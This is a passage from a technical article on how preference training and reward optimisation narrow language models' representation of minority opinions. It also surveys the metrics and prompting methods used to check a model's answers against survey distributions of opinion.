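β ln Z − β Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/g(k))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy q. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which can't be negative and is zero only when q equals g. So the unique best policy is g, which we get by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

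For a model that starts at the true 60/30/10 and trains on exact match, the optimum is:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.8% | 29.5% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

At β = 0.01, the model would say B about once in 21 trillion answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for preference training. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), developers often use no penalty on tasks with checkable answers. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

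Under the replicator equation, training for time t without a penalty gives the same distribution as the penalised optimum with β = 1/t, which is s(k) exp(t × r(k)), rescaled to sum to 1. Stopping after 10 units of time therefore gives 97.5/2.4/0.1, just as β = 0.1 does.

When the starting model is accurate, the penalty pulls the new model back towards the true split. This pull weakens as the model gets closer, while the reward for moving towards A stays the same, so the two balance some distance away from it. At β = 0.1, the only starting point that would lead to 60/30/10 is about 3/28/69, a model that nearly always gives one of the two minority answers.

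The penalty does prevent answers from disappearing completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable under any regularisation is therefore too strong, if collapse means that one answer gets all the probability. But this may not help minority views much. In a thousand answers at β = 0.1, C would appear about once, compared with 100 times in a faithful sample.

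### Collapse as the correct solution

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that even a perfect solution to the training problem is often concentrated on one answer. This holds with unlimited computing power and good data, so when a trained model keeps giving the same answer, it doesn't necessarily mean that the optimiser got stuck or that the model explored too little.

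Their argument uses the ratio between two answers at the optimum, where Z cancels:

ln(g(A)/g(B)) = ln(s(A)/s(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

The first term is the starting model's preference. The second is the reward gap divided by β, and the ratio changes exponentially with that gap. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Better optimisers get closer to this result, so a poor one might leave more of the minority intact.

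Researchers have suggested reversing the KL divergence so that it averages over the starting model's answers instead of the new model's. In other settings, people associate this version with covering all the possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is different but can be just as lopsided when β is small. For the group of 100, their formula gives about 90/8/2 at β = 0.1. That's much better for B and C than 97.5/2.4/0.1, but C still gets only a fifth of its share.

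GX-Chen and colleagues also asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the full reward. All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this. When two answers have equal rewards, the second term vanishes and the optimum keeps their starting ratio at any β, so a model that began by answering 1 four times as often as 2 should have kept doing so. The feedback loop and luck in the early batches could account for the rest. Dymetman suggests another cause, which is that when the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a low β can favour removing the last few invalid answers over keeping a variety of valid ones.

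The formula applies more directly to survey answers, since under exact match a more popular answer has a higher expected reward. But the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose wouldn't suit surveys. It raises the rewards of rarer answers until all answers above a quality threshold are equally likely, which is sensible for a puzzle with several right solutions. If all three survey answers passed the threshold, the model would show the group of 100 as split into even thirds.

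Sinha and colleagues' remedy happens to fit surveys better. They divide each reward by how often the model currently gives that answer, and prove that the model then settles at probabilities proportional to the original rewards. Under exact match, the expected rewards are the population's shares, so for a population split 60/30/10, the model would settle at 60/30/10. On average, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to its population share minus its current probability, as in training on log loss.

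The method estimates each answer's frequency from a small group of attempts, and an answer that doesn't appear in the group gets no boost. In a group of 16, an answer with a 1% chance per attempt is absent about 85% of the time. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with many valid solutions and on the design of drug molecules, but not on opinions. The share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on one set of puzzles and from 32% to 90% on another.

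### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

RLHF replaces recorded answers with a reward model's scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that minority views can still go missing even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences.

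Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that the share of people who prefer response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. If 60% prefer the first response, exp(r₁ − r₂) must equal 60/40, or 1.5. A perfect reward model therefore records the split exactly, as a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The next stage of training then exaggerates the split. The optimum multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.41/β), which is the same as 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With an even start and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model chooses the majority's response 98% of the time. The same calculation for other splits gives:

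| Share who prefer the majority's response | Model's choice at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Exact match would favour the majority answer somewhat less in a 60/40 population. Its reward gap is 0.2 instead of 0.41, so at β = 0.1 a model that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up giving the majority answer 88% of the time.

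The solution in the β = 1 column depends on the even start. Xiao and colleagues show that the model reproduces the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the starting model gives all valid responses equal probability. Suppose the model starts out 99 to 1 against the response that 60% of people prefer. It would then give this majority response only 1.5% of the time at β = 1, and 37% of the time at β = 0.1.

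A starting model's preferences are often lopsided when the responses are long. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. The starting model's preference was very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below 1. A single-letter survey answer avoids that problem, but the starting model may still give some letters much higher probabilities than others.

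Their correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spread. Training maximises

Σ q(k) (r(k) − ln q(k))

The second part, −Σ q(k) ln q(k), is the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for an even split. The best policy is then exp(r(k)), rescaled to add up to 1, and no longer depends on the starting model. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry share when there are two responses, and its standard extension when there are more. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term of this kind works, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum.

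The guarantee requires that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that training finds the true optimum, and that the reward model is accurate, with rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, where differences are log odds. An exact-match reward is not on that scale. Adding the same entropy bonus to rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce shares of 43%, 32% and 26%, which greatly overstates the minority answers.

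The method is also hard to apply in practice, because its guarantee covers every possible string of tokens and most strings are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small model, the model failed to write natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They therefore made a conditional version that uses the entropy bonus only for responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and the ordinary penalty for the others. This kept the text readable and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Gibberish should be less of an obstacle in a multiple-choice survey, which has only a handful of valid answers.

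Slocum and colleagues take a related approach. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards spread and one that rewards staying close to the starting model, and give each its own weight. With a weight of 1 on spread and 0.1 on closeness, the model that started 99 to 1 against the majority's response would choose it 49% of the time, much nearer to the true 60%. In their experiments, though, a weight on spread between the standard setting and 1 worked best, because quality began to fall at higher settings. They also point out that some disagreement among raters is just noise, in which case favouring the majority can help.

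### When the totals look right

These results apply to the answers for a single prompt. When the prompt specifies who is answering, as in the earlier example of city and country dwellers, the model can learn a different majority answer for each group, so the combined answers may look quite diverse.

Suppose half of a population splits 90/10 between yes and no, and the other half splits 30/70. Overall, 60% say yes and 40% say no. If the prompt identifies the group, exact-match accuracy is highest when the model always answers yes for the first group and no for the second. Its answers then split 50/50 overall, only 10 percentage points from the truth. Yet the model never gives the minority answer in either group, and these minorities make up a fifth of the population.

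The total can even be exactly right when a model gives every group its most common answer. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that splits 80/20 between yes and no, and the rest belong to one that splits 30/70. The overall split is again 60/40, and the model's answers also come to 60% yes and 40% no, but 24% of people hold a view that the model never gives for their group. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped favouring the majority answer. Testing for this requires comparing answers from people whom the prompt describes in the same way.

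The harm from scoring by exact match depends on how much people who fit the prompt's description still disagree. If the prompt contained enough information to settle each person's answer, they would all give the same answer, and exact match would erase no one's view. Disagreement may be large when the prompt describes the public as a whole, and much smaller when it gives a detailed profile of one person.

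### Majority-vote labels

Developers sometimes remove minority views before training begins, by asking several people to judge the same item and keeping only the majority's verdict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that developers of many prominent systems have done this with preference data, treating the disagreement as noise. A response that wins 51% to 49% then gets the same label as one that wins 99% to 1%.

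For the group of 100, the label would be A. Under exact match, A's expected reward rises from 0.6 to 1 and the other answers' rewards fall to 0, so a model starting at 60/30/10 with β = 1 ends at 80/15/5 instead of 68/25/7. A strictly proper score such as log loss can't fix this. It rewards a model for matching the data, and because everyone in the data now appears to have chosen A, log loss would lead to 100/0/0.

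The effect is weaker when few people rate each item. If three people from a 60/40 population judge each of many similar items, the majority label favours the more common view on about 65% of them, which is close to the true share. With 25 people per item, the figure is about 85%. Hiring more raters therefore gives a less accurate picture of how people divide if only the majority verdict is kept, but a more accurate one if the individual votes are kept.

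## How to check a distribution of opinion

To check a claim that 60% of people support a law, you need to know which people, which law and when. Distributional calibration means that the share of each answer a model states or samples matches the share in a named population. Checking it requires a population, a question with fixed wording and options, a date, and answers from enough people.

Researchers usually get all of these from existing opinion polls. Much of this practice goes back to OpinionQA, a dataset introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US pollster. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Each poll typically has thousands of respondents, and Pew supplies weights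 that correct for groups it reached too often or too rarely. Santurkar and colleagues compared the weighted share of people who chose each option with the token probability each of nine models gave that option's letter. All 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. They call the dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because exactly matching a population's opinions may not be desirable.

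The target can change with how refusals are counted, whether answers are weighted, and when the survey was run. If another 25 people had refused to answer alongside the group of 100, counting them would turn 60/30/10 into 48/24/8, with 20% refusing. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and compare them separately. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses unweighted answers from OpinionQA, so its targets describe the people on Pew's panel, not the US public. The Pew questions in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) come from 2017 to 2021, so a model that described opinion in 2026 perfectly would score lower on them wherever people had since changed their minds.

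### Survey noise

So far the 100 people have been the whole population. Now suppose they are a random sample from a much larger population that splits 60/30/10. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 respondents, A's share would fall below 50% or above 70% in about one survey in 20.

A perfect model would therefore seem to make mistakes. The table shows the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the true shares and the survey's.

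| Respondents | Standard error of a 60% share | Average distance of a perfect model from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 0.23 |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.02 |

Sampling noise is a serious problem for small groups. A single Pew survey contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to Rennard and Xypolopoulos. In their data, the average distance between a group's answers and the whole public's was about 0.04 for groups defined by gender and 0.09 for those defined by religion. With 30 respondents, the noise is as large as the differences a model is supposed to reproduce.

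One remedy is to pool as much human data as possible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) ran its models on only about 100 respondents per question but always estimated the human shares from the full survey.

Datasets in which people label texts often have only a few raters per item. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) found that in a set of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, all five raters chose the same severity for only 4.1%. Five votes can show that people disagree, but they don't reliably show what share of people holds each view, and scoring a model against them can favor one that leaves out a minority. If 60% of a population would choose A, 30% B and 10% C, there is a 59% chance that none of five raters chooses C. Over many such items, a model that states 60/40/0 would have an average total variation distance of 0.222 from the votes, slightly better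 than the 0.228 for a model that states the true shares. With so few raters, it's safer to average the Brier or log loss over the individual votes than to use total variation distance, although Baan and colleagues describe that distance as a proper scoring rule.

A model's error can also be expressed as the size of a human survey with similar sampling error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) looks for how many simulated answers can be used to calculate a confidence interval that still covers the human figure with high probability. The formula behind the table gives a rougher estimate. On a 60/30/10 question, a model with a total variation distance of 0.20 is about as far off as a poll of six or seven people.

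### Measures of distance and spread

Let p(k) be the share of people who give answer k and q(k) the model's share.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos interpret total variation distance, ½ Σ |q(k) − p(k)|, as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m(k) = (p(k) + q(k))/2:

½ Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/m(k))

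The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. Unlike the log loss, it stays finite when the model gives no probability to an answer that some people chose, because m(k), the average of the model's and the population's probabilities for answer k, is still above zero.

Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, is for ordered answers. It is the smallest average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If P(k) and Q(k) are the total shares at or below option k, and the options are one step apart, it equals

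Σ |Q(k) − P(k)|

where k runs over every option but the last. The ranked probability score squares the same kind of difference. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its maximum, which is the number of options minus one, and subtract the result from 1 to get a score for agreement. They chose this measure because total variation distance ignores how far apart the answers are. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1.

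The other two measures look only at spread. The ratio of standard deviations divides the model's standard deviation by people's, so it also needs an ordered scale. The collision ratio, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, works with any set of options. It divides the chance that two independent draws from the model agree, Σ q(k)², by the same chance for two random people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. For the 60/30/10 population, two people agree 46% of the time, as often as if they were choosing evenly among 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 options.

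Suppose A, B and C stand for "support", "neutral" and "oppose". Five possible models of the 60/30/10 population score as follows:

| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein (steps) | Ratio of standard deviations | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| 60/10/30 | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1 |
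| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.164 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.17 |
| 10/30/60 | 0.50 | 0.198 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a population splits 60/30/10 from support to opposition. By total variation distance, model answers of 80/15/5 and 60/10/30 are equally far from that split. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, 80/15/5 is closer. By Wasserstein distance, 60/10/30 is closer, because it triples the opposition but moves only 20% of answers by one step. A model that gives 10/30/60 reverses the population's opinions but matches its spread exactly, so a measure of spread needs to be used with a measure of distance.

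A model can also come closer to people's answers overall while losing their diversity. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models on World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. A version of Tulu 3 70B trained on survey answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.55, compared with 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (lower is closer). But Tulu's ratio of standard deviations was 0.50, compared with 0.87 for Gemini, which means Tulu kept only half of the human spread. Tulu would be the better choice for simulating an average response, but its narrow spread is a reason to hesitate if minority views might be erased.

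Several measures together can show what kind of mistake a model makes. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) combines a version of Wasserstein distance with the differences in mean and standard deviation. Researchers can then trace a change in the distance to a shift in average opinion or to too much or too little spread.

A score also needs reference points. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) calculated two for OpinionQA in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. The average Wasserstein distance from the original survey was 0.031 for resampled human respondents and 0.178 for an equal split across the options. A model at 0.10 has therefore closed 53% of the gap between the equal split and the human resample. Suh and colleagues call the equal split an upper bound, but some of the models they prompted did worse. Meister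 and colleagues asked people to guess how various groups had answered, and the guesses were off by an average total variation distance of 0.250. That is a low standard for a model, since people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposing party.

### Confidence calibration when people disagree

Baan and colleagues showed that checking a model's confidence against majority votes penalises it for reporting exactly what share of people chose each answer. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the fraction of top answers that were correct, and averages the gaps.

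Calibration error can also fall sharply when a model's predictions get only slightly closer to the spread of human opinion. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities with a single temperature, to the ordinary model in their experiment. The calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from people's shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer puzzles had a distance near zero. As a benchmark for a good result, they scored 20 of the 100 human votes on each puzzle as if they were a model's prediction. With or without temperature scaling, the model made large errors far more often than these samples did.

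Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with people on each item separately. They use total variation distance, the difference in entropy (a measure of spread), and a check on whether the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do. For the 60/30/10 population, a model that gives 80/15/5 passes the ranking check, but one that gives 60/10/30 fails it.

A later reply, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), keeps expected calibration error but changes what counts as correct. It compares the model's top answer with a randomly chosen rater's answer instead of the majority's. A model that is 60% confident in A then counts as calibrated if 60% of raters say A.

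One demonstration uses artificial data in three clusters. Raters agree completely about two and split 70/30 over the third, where the majority label is always the same. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its error against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against random raters rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Fitting the temperature to individual raters' labels avoids this problem, and one label per item was enough to match the results from the full distribution.

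The revised test is still fairly weak. It checks only the top answer, so a model that gives 60/0/40 for a 60/30/10 population passes. It also averages over all items that have the same confidence, so if a model gives 60% for two questions on which the real shares are 80% and 40%, its errors cancel.

### Calibration and informativeness

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give its user almost no information. In the earlier example of city and country dwellers, half the population splits 90/6/4, the other half splits 30/54/16, and the total is 60/30/10. A model that answers "60/30/10" for both groups is right on average about the people it describes that way, but its answer doesn't show how the groups differ.

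A decomposition of the Brier score separates the two qualities. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits it to Murphy in 1973, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it to every strictly proper score and any finite number of answers:

expected Brier loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

- Uncertainty is the expected loss from always stating the overall shares, 1 − Σ p(k)², or 0.54 here.
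- To find the resolution, sort people by the distribution that the model stated for them. Resolution is the average squared distance between the actual shares in each of these sets and the overall shares.
- Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated shares and the actual shares in each set. Bröcker calls this the reliability term, although a higher value is worse.

Four models of the city and country dwellers compare as follows. The last column gives a measure explained below the table.

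| What the model states | Miscalibration | Resolution | Expected Brier loss | Distinctive profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall shares for both groups | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | undefined |
| Each group's true shares | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 100% on each group's modal answer | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| The two groups' shares, swapped | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.99 | −1 |

Stating the overall shares reproduces the national 60/30/10 exactly, and so does swapping the groups' answers. The swap doesn't lower resolution either, since the swapped answers separate the groups as well as the true ones do. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. Giving each group's most common answer fails that test. Its loss is slightly higher than that of a model that doesn't know who lives in the city, because its overconfidence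 adds more to the loss than its knowledge of the groups removes.

Distinctive profile correlation, which Ma and colleagues use, tests whether a model knows how groups differ. For each question, group and answer, it takes two numbers:

- the model's share for the group minus the model's share for everyone
- the human share for the group minus the human share for everyone

The measure is the correlation between these two lists of numbers. If a model gives everyone the same distribution, its list contains only zeros and the correlation is undefined. When answers are sampled, however, random variation usually produces a correlation near zero instead.

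Subtracting the overall shares matters because a model tends to repeat its errors across groups, so almost any comparison between groups would look impressive without the correction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the similarity between a model's errors for people with two stated traits, such as Black Republicans, and its errors for an unrelated group. The median was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the errors point in exactly the same direction.

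Ma and colleagues tested the measure on OpinionQA by drawing every respondent's answer from the question's overall shares, ignoring who the respondent was. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the groups' real answers was only 0.007, since most groups are fairly close to the public as a whole. The distinctive profile correlation was −0.001. An untrained model that read each respondent's profile had a much worse divergence, 0.169, but a better correlation, 0.218, so the two measures ranked the two methods in opposite orders.

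The correlation shows the direction of group differences but not their size. In the table, giving each group's most common answer scores 0.98 even though it leaves out every minority opinion in both groups. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, distance and group differences together.

### How answers go together

A model can match the population's answers to each question and still be wrong about how those answers combine. If 60% of people support one law and 60% support another, the share who support both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Someone looking for a coalition behind both laws needs to know that share, and can't work it out from the two separate results.

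*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. It compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer for a group. One was a prompt describing the group. The other was OpinionGPT, which adds a component for each group, trained separately on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. When each question was scored separately, OpinionGPT improved on the unprompted model by more than the prompt did for eight of the ten groups.

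Williams and colleagues then calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers. For every pair of questions, they measured how strongly the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. This gives 15,225 correlations for people and as many for each method, and they checked how well the two lists agreed:

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the human pattern (1 is perfect) |
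|---|---|
| Prompt describing the group | 0.158 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Human answers, shuffled to break the links | −0.004 |
| One random half of the human respondents compared with the other | 0.999 |

The prompt did slightly better than OpinionGPT here, reversing the earlier ranking, but both methods fell far short of the human benchmark. Survey noise can't explain the gap, because the two halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, agreement rose to 0.240 for the prompt and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT. Both methods used one small model, so larger models might do better.

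The test also measures how answers are related across groups, not across individuals. It can show that groups with more trust in strangers tend to be less religious, but not whether the more trusting people within a group are less religious. Williams and colleagues sampled every answer independently, so no simulated person filled in a whole questionnaire. They suggest letting the model see its earlier answers, which would allow a comparison at the level of individuals. Separate percentages for each question can't allow this, however accurate they are, because they don't show which answers came from the same person.

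## Prompting tests: stating a distribution versus sampling from it

With these measures, researchers can ask a single model about the same population in several ways and see which kind of reply comes closest to survey results. The model's knowledge stays the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from how it expresses that knowledge.

Meister and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2024. They asked five models about 100 contentious OpinionQA questions, 100 questions from international surveys, and 235 books. For the books they collected their own data, by asking 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 titles. The models had to answer for a group, such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country, and they expressed the group's answers in three ways:

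- the token probabilities of the answer letters
- a string of 30 sampled answers, such as ABBBAABD and so on
- written percentages

Some prompts only named the group, while others also gave the actual share of the group that chose each answer to five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three datasets, so lower is better.

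| Model (2024 versions) | Written percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |

Every model was most accurate when it wrote out percentages. For all three models that supplied raw token probabilities, those probabilities were less accurate than an equal split across the options, which uses no information about the group and scored 0.363.

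Meister and colleagues also report a distance of 0.712 for putting all the weight on the group's true modal answer, but this figure seems inconsistent with the others. The distance should equal one minus the modal answer's share, so 0.712 would mean that the most common answer averages only 29%. On a four-option question, people would then be divided almost evenly, and an equal split would score about 0.13 at most. The 0.712 may be missing the factor of one half in the definition of total variation distance. If so, the correct figure is 0.356, and always giving the modal answer is about as accurate as an equal split. It would also be much more accurate than GPT-4's token probabilities, which would mean that GPT-4 often favoured an answer that wasn't the most common, rather than just exaggerating the majority view.

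### The biased coin

A model might do badly on surveys because it doesn't know what people think. Meister and colleagues' biased coin test rules out a similar lack of knowledge because the prompt stated the odds. The token probabilities were still often far from the stated odds, but the written percentages and the strings of 30 flips were much closer.

The individual flips were less reliable than the totals, however. Within GPT-4's strings, the probability of heads changed from one position to the next.

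Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each draw came from a separate request. The models did modestly better when they produced many draws in one reply. *Failure to Mix* (2025) considers two ways to exploit this: request a long string of answers and keep only the last, or shuffle the string and keep one answer. It predicts that neither would work well.

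*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds the same failure as Jang and colleagues, even in Gemini 3.0 Pro, and adds that a model's choices can depend on the order of the options. When asked for a random pick from left, right, up, down and fire, models tended to pick "up", but when "up" and "down" were listed first, the models tended to pick "left" and "right". If the same thing happens with survey questions, reordering the options could change which opinions a simulated population appears to hold.

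### How much of the gap is real

Meister and colleagues call the difference between what a model can state and what it can sample the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They define it as

(distance of the 30-answer strings ÷ distance of the written percentages) − 1

For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. It's 44% for Claude Opus and 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is the smallest partly because the percentages it wrote were the least accurate, so a small gap isn't necessarily a good sign.

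Some of the gap is also noise. Thirty answers can't reproduce a distribution exactly, and Meister and colleagues calculate that even a perfect sampler would be 0.115 away from the truth on average. If GPT-4 had drawn its 30 answers at random from its own written percentages, its distance would have risen from 0.229 to about 0.256, assuming the two errors are roughly independent. That accounts for a little over half of the actual rise to 0.278. The same calculation explains less than a third of the rise for Claude Opus, so Opus was less accurate at sampling from the distribution than at stating it, even after allowing for noise.

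Temperature scaling made the token probabilities more accurate. For each dataset and prompt type, Meister and colleagues chose the single temperature that brought them closest to the human answers. This cut GPT-4's distance to the human answers from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the 0.363 for an equal split, so the token probabilities did contain useful information about the groups. But choosing the temperature required the survey results, which someone using a model to predict a survey won't have.

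The result for Llama 3 70B is odd. A very high temperature makes any set of non-zero probabilities almost equal, which would score about 0.363, yet the "best" temperature scored worse, at 0.469. Perhaps the search covered too narrow a range, or treated some options as having zero probability. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether a better temperature would have helped Llama.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

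Many simulations send the same question to a model several times and count the answers, instead of using token probabilities or strings. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with written percentages on three surveys, using 15 models. The three methods tested were written percentages averaged over three replies, five answers to the same prompt, and one answer to each of five rewordings of the prompt.

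They scored agreement with Santurkar and colleagues' measure, where 100 is a perfect match. When the prompt named no group, written percentages averaged 80 across the five models in their main results, and the other two methods each averaged 64. Naming the group hardly changed these figures.

Five answers can only produce shares in steps of 20 points, and even a perfect sampler would average about 86 out of 100 on a 60/30/10 question with ordered options. Kambhatla and colleagues also set the temperature to 0.7 for the repeated prompt, which favours the more likely answers. Still, 64 is far below 86, so the small number of answers can't be the whole explanation.

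Written percentages didn't always score higher than repeated answers. OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of the five models, scored 65 on OpinionQA with written percentages and 72 with repeated answers. Writing a sensible distribution seems to require a reasonably capable model.

Kambhatla and colleagues then used human data to correct the results. They fitted a formula that predicts the share of people who chose an option from the share a model gave it, and they tested the formula on new questions. After this correction, all three methods scored about 85. These similar scores don't show that repeated sampling contains the same information as written percentages and only needs adjusting. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for prompts without a group were exactly 80.3, across four different models. This would be expected if the formula gave every option the same share regardless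 of the model's answers. An equal split can be fairly accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model has any information about the population.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier made a larger comparison with a single model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they either asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group or asked it once for the group's percentages.

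The single request was closer to the survey in 77% of cases and matched the spread of opinion much better. The standard deviation of the written distributions was too high by 0.042 on average, while that of the sampled answers was too low by 0.423. Often all 20 sampled answers were identical. This helped sampling when a group really was close to unanimous, because the written percentages tended to show more disagreement than there was.

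The comparison is imperfect because Gong, Sanders and Schneier asked the model to justify every sampled answer before giving it, but asked for a justification with only half of the written distributions. Reasoning made the written distributions very slightly more accurate, but it may have the opposite effect on sampled answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compared simulated shoppers with real ones, found that asking for explicit reasoning made the distribution of sampled choices less accurate across model families and sizes.

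Gong, Sanders and Schneier also used the wording of the question and the group to partly predict how wrong a written distribution would be. Their formula explained about half of the variation in error on questions they hadn't used to fit it. The same approach failed completely for sampled answers. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions still need a human survey.

### Results for 2026 models

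More capable models are still more accurate when they state a distribution than when they sample from it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. One prompt asked for the person's answer, and the other asked for the probability of each option. They pooled the results and compared them with the survey using Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. On the World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.274 with single answers and 0.037 with stated probabilities. On a survey of US social attitudes, the scores were 0.082 and 0.017.

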